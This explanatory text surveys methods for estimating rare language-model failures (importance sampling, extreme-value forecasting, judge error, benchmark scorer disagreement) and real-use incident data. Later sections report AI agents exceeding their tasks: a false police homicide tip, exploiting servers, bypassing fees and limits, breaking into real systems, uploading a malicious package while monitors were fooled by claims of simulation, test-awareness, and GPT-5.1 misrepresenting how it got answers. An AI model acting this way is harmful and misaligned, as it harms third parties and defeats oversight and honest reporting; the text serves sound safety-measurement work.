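Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models respond harmfully to the same request. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). For each request, they first took one response with the model always choosing the most probable next word, then 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1. A trained classifier judged all the responses. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

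| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from the change in temperature. But the share also kept rising with more responses at temperature 1, so repetition matters too. Broadwater and Broadwater saw the same pattern with 150 responses per prompt.

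The models' ranking also changed with the number of responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few responses per request, but on more after about 1,000. To see how this can happen, suppose model A responds harmfully half the time to 10 of 100 requests and never to the other 90, while model B responds harmfully one time in a thousand to all 100. With one response per request, A fails on about five requests and B usually on none. After 10,000 responses per request, A has failed on 10 and B on all 100. Model B is safer for people who ask once, but an attacker who repeats each request many times can get harmful responses to more requests from B than from A.

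### Estimating r(x) from fewer responses

Sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests means judging more than three million responses per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this number by applying importance sampling to the responses instead of the inputs. They drew responses from an altered model that produces harmful responses much more often, then weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

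Angell and colleagues looked for an altered model that was more harmful than the original but still close to it. A model made as harmful as possible might give harmful responses that the original would almost never write. Most responses would then get a weight close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a handful of them. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

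The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. With 500 responses, it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary responses to such a request have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), in tests of 20 questions each. The reduction in responses needed was larger when the fault was rarer.

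Estimates of smaller probabilities are harder to check. If r(x) is one in a thousand, 10,000 responses contain about ten harmful ones, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues' comparison excludes any request that got no harmful responses in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, their method gives a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling. The estimate might also be that low because the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful response that the original gives, which is the problem of missed failure regions again.

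In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri measure failure rates under conditions where failures are common and extrapolate the trend to the original model, instead of reweighting. They took prompts that had produced no harmful response in 100 tries and predicted which would produce at least one in 100,000. On one four-billion-parameter model, their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. This tested only ranking, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The method also needs a related model that fails often, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the trend may not hold in other settings.

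### New wordings of the same request

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. (It refused to reword the other four.) The estimated chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

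The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high, which is called the optimizer's curse. Angell and colleagues checked for this by sampling 100 new, ordinary responses to each of 100 requests and to its worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Most of the effect of wording is therefore not due to choosing the highest estimate.

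They also used the estimates to predict the risk from prompts that they hadn't tested. Let F(τ) be the share of tested prompts for which r(x) is at most τ. If new prompts come from the same distribution, then

chance that at least one of n new prompts has r(x) above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the tested prompts get a harmful response more than 10% of the time, a set of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted the risk from the other 70% well.

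Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it can predict the risk from new requests. The formula also predicts zero chance of any risk above the highest one already measured, however many prompts people send, because F(τ) is 1 there.

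### Rare inputs to a model that always answers the same way

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that are rare because of the input. They gave the first formal statement of the problem for language models, and credit earlier work with considering it for computer vision. They call it low-probability estimation. Given a distribution of inputs D, a model M and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output, the task is to estimate

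P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

In these experiments, the model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input is random. A "failure" means the model outputs one particular token. The inputs are random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish text or Python code. The models are tiny, with one, two or four layers.

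Because the models were small, Wu and Hilton could measure the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per source. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would probably not find even one failure.

They compared four methods. Two use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the target token. The simpler one changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

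Quadratic logit decomposition can make an estimate without finding a failing input. It records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. A fourth, very simple method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

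Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The random walk had the advantage in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search are worth developing, because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because all codes are about equally likely. They also acknowledge that their experiments are far from realistic. Real prompts aren't strings of independent tokens, and a harmful output is rarely a single token.

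### When underestimates cost more

Comparing estimates of tiny probabilities requires a suitable error measure. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. An estimate of one in 100,000 has a squared error 81 times that of an estimate of zero, so a method that always answers "never" can look excellent. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

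loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because some methods often gave zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring, using a formula they fitted to the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real test. They propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

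loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines whether overestimates or underestimates cost more. To average over many targets, they multiply each loss by p^(α−2), so that being wrong by a given factor costs about the same however rare the event is. With ε close to zero, the losses are:

| Setting | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
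|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| α = 1.5 (symmetric) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| α = 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

They also developed an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 samples of the model's internal activity, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it takes 20 stages to reach the target, the estimate is about 0.4²⁰, or one in 90 million.

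The estimates were the same for both values of α, but which estimator scored better depended on α. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while the new estimator was less biased but varied more from token to token. With α = 1.5, the new estimator did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its tendency to overestimate helped it avoid the heavy penalty for underestimating.

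A tester therefore has to choose the error measure to suit the estimate's purpose. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing research methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. They also offer an optional setting that gives rarer events more weight.

The choice of α also affects what an honest but uncertain estimator should report. Suppose the evidence makes two probabilities equally likely, one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With α = 2, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is their ordinary average, about one in 200,000. With α = 1.5, it is one in 10 million, because the multiplier p^(α−2) gives more weight to the rarer possibility. A developer planning for a billion uses should expect about 5,000 failures on average, which matches the estimate for α = 2, whereas the estimate for α = 1.5 would give only 100. The symmetric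 setting, α = 1.5, is better suited to a researcher who mainly wants to get the order of magnitude right.

The settings for catastrophic risks bring back a version of the forecaster's dilemma. With α = 3, an estimate of 100% never has a loss above 0.5, however rare the event, and an estimate of half the true probability has a loss of exactly 0.5. A method that always predicted certain failure would therefore score at least as well as one that always estimated half the true probability, although only the second could tell common failures from rare ones. An auditor who uses such a setting also needs to check that the estimates distinguish between cases.

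The evidence for all this comes from Wu and Hilton's tiny models. Even the reference probabilities are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers usually test a model on far fewer queries than its users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a small sample to forecast the highest risk in a much larger one. The risk of a query x, written r(x), is the chance that it produces a particular harmful behaviour.

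They convert each risk into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

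ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log r, where r is the risk, by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the top 1% have a risk of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Between these two levels, −log r falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.7 and then 1.8, which gives a forecast risk of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

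Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, two of them without safety training, with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests, they defined a query's risk as the probability that the model would respond with one fixed harmful text, because they could compute that without generating any responses. The table compares the average errors of their forecasts, in powers of ten, with those of forecasts from a log-normal curve.

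| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal curve does worse because it is fitted to all the queries, so the many ordinary ones largely determine its shape. The extreme-value method uses only the ten riskiest queries.

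An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

In a smaller test that came closer to measuring real harm, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts of whether the highest risk would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time. This test left less room for large errors because, with at most 500 responses per query, the lowest nonzero risk they could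 observe was 0.2%.

They also forecast which system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. The advantage was much smaller for the forecasts that matter most, those made when no tested prompt has yet made the bad answer more likely than not. There the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal curve.

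### When the extrapolation fails

Each forecast relies on only ten observations, so small changes in the sample can change it a lot. In the worked example, if the top 0.1% of queries had a risk of at least one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this as a general feature of such methods, which use only a small number of extreme observations. Their accuracy depends on that number rather than on the size of the whole sample.

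The sample may also contain no queries of the most dangerous kind. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a cipher and gets a harmful response half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these. If it includes none, the ten highest risks all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 might still be 1.7%. But those 100,000 queries would include about ten in the cipher, each with a risk of 50%, and the ten observed risks would give no sign that the line jumps beyond them.

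The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. A forecast from a beta test could therefore be accurate for ordinary users but much too low for attackers.

The researchers extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They had no practical way to check a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and instead trains AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. This would give developers a better basis for deciding whether to release a system, though it wouldn't necessarily make the worst cases milder.

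### Judge errors at low failure rates

All these estimates count what the judge calls harmful. When failures are rare, even a good judge can produce far more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose 10 of 100,000 outputs are truly harmful, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

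Fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the apparent failure rate is 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Taking more samples doesn't correct the estimate, because the false alarms increase in proportion to the number of samples.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, there is a standard correction. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

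true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

But this requires knowing f extremely well. If f is 1.0% and the tester believes it is 0.9%, the corrected failure rate is 0.12%, twelve times the true rate. If the tester believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. To keep this error to about a tenth of the true failure rate, people would have to measure f by checking about 100 million harmless outputs.

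Having people review the 1,009 flagged outputs is much cheaper. The reviewers would have to be careful, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add ten "failures", about as many as the real ones. They would also never see the harmful output that the judge missed. Missing one in ten hardly affects the estimated failure rate, but it could matter a great deal if the judge misses every failure of a particular kind.

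Counting the requests that fail at least once is even more sensitive to false alarms with 10,000 responses per request than with Broadwater and Broadwater's 150. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 50,000 harmless responses, that alone would produce the 18% that Angell and colleagues report for Olmo-3-7B. The same false-alarm rate couldn't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the judge is probably detecting a real difference between the models, but the lowest figures in their table deserve the most caution.

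Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem and can make a single mistake count for more. Suppose each real failure has a weight of 0.001, and the judge wrongly flags a refusal that the original model writes twice as often as the altered model. That refusal gets a weight of 2, so it counts as much as 2,000 real failures.

### The same responses under five scorers

Two judges can also give different verdicts without either making an obvious mistake, because they apply different definitions of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and its own scorer (a judge model with its instructions and threshold). They collected one response to every prompt from each of 13 open models, then ran all five scorers on all the responses.

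The responses to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, got very different results:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific, convincing help | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance against policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

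Every scorer judged the same responses, so the eightfold difference between the highest and lowest failure rates comes entirely from the scoring. These rates are much higher than those of rare harms, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell didn't test whether scorers disagree more or less when failures are rare.

Across all the benchmarks, changing the scorer shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. But the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive.

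The choice of scorer and prompts had little effect on which models ranked as the safest or least safe. It mattered much more in the middle of the ranking, where one model trained for finance moved nine places. A developer comparing two similar models could therefore reverse the result by choosing another benchmark.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched these categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the prompts. When they read the cases on which scorers disagreed most, they found many borderline ones, such as refusals that went on to discuss the topic, or explanations of how a data breach exposes private information. With more responses, researchers could estimate more precisely how often such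 cases occur, but someone would still have to decide whether they count as failures.

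## Observations of systems in use

Records from real use include situations that no tester thought to try. They only give a failure probability if people notice the failures, report them and know how many uses they came from. On average,

number of reports = uses × failure probability × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose a company reports ten failures in 10 million uses. The failure rate is one in a million if the company noticed and reported every failure, but 20 in a million if it noticed one failure in ten and reported half of those. A rise in reports could likewise come from more failures, more use or a more careful search.

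Many collections of failures don't record how much the systems were used. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both exceeded its task and showed some element of deception. That percentage isn't a reliable estimate for all such failures, because striking cases are more likely to be published and well-hidden ones are less likely to be found. The catalogue does show that such failures happen, which a small test could easily miss.

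### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things that Claude models did on other people's websites. It covers four kinds of action:

| Action | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server | Running a calculation on a university's server | Several evaluations |
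| Submitting a sensitive form | Sending the police an invented tip | Evaluations and internal use |
| Getting around an access token or a fee | Querying a state agency's database without paying | An evaluation and internal use |
| Using link shorteners to avoid a limit on address length | Shortening an address that a tool would have rejected | Internal use |

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, the search began in July with cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access, then widened to evaluations that were deliberately given access, and then to less serious cases. When the report came out in October, Anthropic was still checking internal use and training runs. The mix of cases therefore partly reflects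 where the company had looked by then. People outside the company, including the operator of a link shortener, also noticed some of the behaviour.

The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page that covered an unsolved murder but did not describe the killer, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby.

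ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police department's timeline. The model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police learned of it on October 7 (Anthropic's report gives October 8). Anthropic therefore discovered the tip after 72 days, and the police learned of it at least nine days after that. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

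The police had little chance of detecting the failure, because the model left the name and contact fields empty and the department's system flagged the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. A failure rate calculated in August would have included no false tips. Late discovery also distorts comparisons between models, because people have had less time to find a new model's failures than an old one's.

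Readers can't compute a failure rate from the report because it gives examples of each kind of action, not a complete count of cases from a known number of runs. Park notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, but that range is too wide to use as a denominator and doesn't cover internal use.

Even an exact failure rate per run might not be the relevant figure. Suppose a model that visits random pages reaches a police tip form once in 10,000 runs and submits an invented tip each time. It fails in 0.01% of runs but on 100% of its visits to the form. A developer planning more runs on random pages would want the first figure, while someone who wants the model to help people fill in government forms would need the second.

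It is also unclear what counts as one failure. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. Those could count as 20 failures or as one mistake repeated 20 times.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It has since built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. That is useful against repeats, but the test used only failures that Anthropic had already found, so it is weak evidence that the tools would block other kinds.

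### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's September assessment covered four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it on. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one incident consisted of four runs against the same target.

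The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. It missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained the fourth incident.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

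Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate set of tests, which provide a third possible rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran these tests and had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

| Runs with a failure | Divided by | Rate |
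|---|---|---|
| 6, from the first search | 141,000 transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7, from both searches | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 9, in AISI's tests | 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise | 1 in 5 |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 14 million. They are for different failures in different circumstances, and the 481 million transcripts include many tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the transcripts are logs of subagents, so a transcript isn't always a separate use. None of these figures is the failure rate for customers. The models in both sets of incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect Anthropic's released models.

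AISI's figure is the easiest to interpret because the failures and the runs come from the same small set of tests. If the runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to one model on that exercise.

The large search is reassuring only if it would have found most other incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that finds 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The four may also be unusually easy to find, since Anthropic already knew about them.

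The first stage of the two-stage scan works like a surrogate, using a test that takes little compute to select transcripts for a closer look. Searching for internet addresses suits this kind of failure because a model that attacks a real website will normally leave an address in the transcript. It would be much less useful for finding deliberately bad advice. A tester could check such a filter for unknown failures by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. But even if 3,000 sampled transcripts contained no failures, the rule of three would only limit the failure rate among unflagged transcripts to about 0.1%, which would allow up to 472,000 missed failures.

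The second stage depends on a language model's judgement, which can fail in the worst cases. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other main incidents but not the one Anthropic considers most concerning, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. If the reasoning that leads to a failure also hides it, monitors will catch a smaller share of these failures than of others.

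A record also shows only one outcome of each situation. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of these runs, so the original record alone had made it look more careful than it was.

### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One reason is that no test had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with an exercise that had no intended solution. Anthropic closed this gap by adding such an exercise after the incidents.

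Another possible problem is that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it believes that a situation is real and 0.1% of the time when it believes that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

If the system never mistakes real use for a test, it will fail five times as often in use as in testing. Running more tests doesn't correct the estimate. With 100,000 independent tests, the tester would see about 190 failures and get a narrow confidence interval, roughly 0.16% to 0.22%, far below the failure rate in use.

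Importance sampling can't correct this either, because recognising a test changes r(x) itself. The method adjusts for how often each kind of prompt appears in tests and in use, but assumes that the model responds to a given prompt the same way in both.

Tests could also overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing is real may be more willing to do harm. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and found that in one of them Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Each time, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how often they would do the same to a real target.

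Counting only the runs in which the model writes that it believes the situation is real is an unreliable way to solve this, and the Mythos 5 incident shows why. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

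In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the setup error, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. A count made in July would therefore have put these incidents in a different category from one made in September.

### Replaying real conversations

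Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI described this method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (December 2025). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's answer and had another model write a new one. They then checked the new answers for faults. One fault they describe is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information.

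The share of faulty answers is a prediction of the failure rate after release, and a developer can later compare it with the rate in live conversations. This comparison is a much more direct check than asking whether a benchmark score looks good. It works best if the same judge labels both sets of answers, because its false alarms will then occur at about the same rate in both.

The comparison is limited to fairly common failures. If a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds ten failures, the predicted rate is one in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000, so a live rate 50% higher than predicted would be consistent with the prediction. If the true rate is one in a million, the replay has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The developer would then have to extrapolate from milder cases, as Jones and colleagues did with their riskiest queries.

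Replayed conversations can also differ from what happens after release. The user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, and nobody responds to the new one. People may also ask a more capable model to do things they wouldn't have asked of its predecessor. Agents are harder to replay than conversations, because a faithful replay requires the websites and files the agent would have used, and letting it act on the real ones could cause the failures the test is meant to predict.

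### Counting miles

Driverless cars have a much better measure of use, because each car records its mileage. Serious crashes are also hard to miss, and in the United States companies have to report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used these records to compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covers driving up to the end of January 2025. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the crashes from the regulator's public data. They adjusted the human crash rates to match the places and types of road where Waymo's cars drove, because a comparison with all American driving would include many motorways and rural roads.

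The comparison covered three outcomes: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%).

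Deaths were too rare to compare on their own. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 deaths on average, with a 54% chance of none. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than average. Measuring its death rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 deaths, or 9 billion miles at the average rate.

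Injury crashes are only a rough proxy for deaths. A fleet of self-driving cars could avoid most collisions at junctions and still have the rare high-speed crashes that are most likely to kill someone. It would then have far fewer injuries than human drivers but not necessarily fewer deaths.

Mileage is also a better measure for cars than the number of prompts or runs is for language models. A mile on one city street is reasonably similar to a mile on the next, and other drivers do not usually look for situations in which a Waymo car will crash. A million ordinary conversations with a language model give little information about what an attacker could do in the next one.

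### A laboratory that checked its own discoveries

Surrogates can also fail in use when the measurement that should correct them relies on another surrogate. This problem is part of the dispute over the automated laboratory that Ma and Zhao describe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it tried to make in 17 days.

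The laboratory chose its targets from computer predictions of which compounds would be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each one, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The laboratory then measured how each product scattered X-rays, and more software compared the result with the pattern expected from the target compound. If the match was poor, the system tried another recipe.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the laboratory's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and found that the predictions often neglected disorder. The predicted crystals gave each element its own positions, but in real materials different elements can share positions. About two thirds of the claimed successes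 were probably disordered versions of the predicted crystals that chemists already knew.

An ordered compound and its disordered version can have very similar X-ray patterns. The software compared each product with the pattern of the predicted compound, so it could misidentify a known material as the new one. Making more samples would not have exposed the mistake, because neither the prediction nor the check accounted for disorder.

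Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The two sides were partly judging different things. A robot that reliably makes a known compound from a recipe it devised is an achievement in automation, but it doesn't add to the number of new materials.
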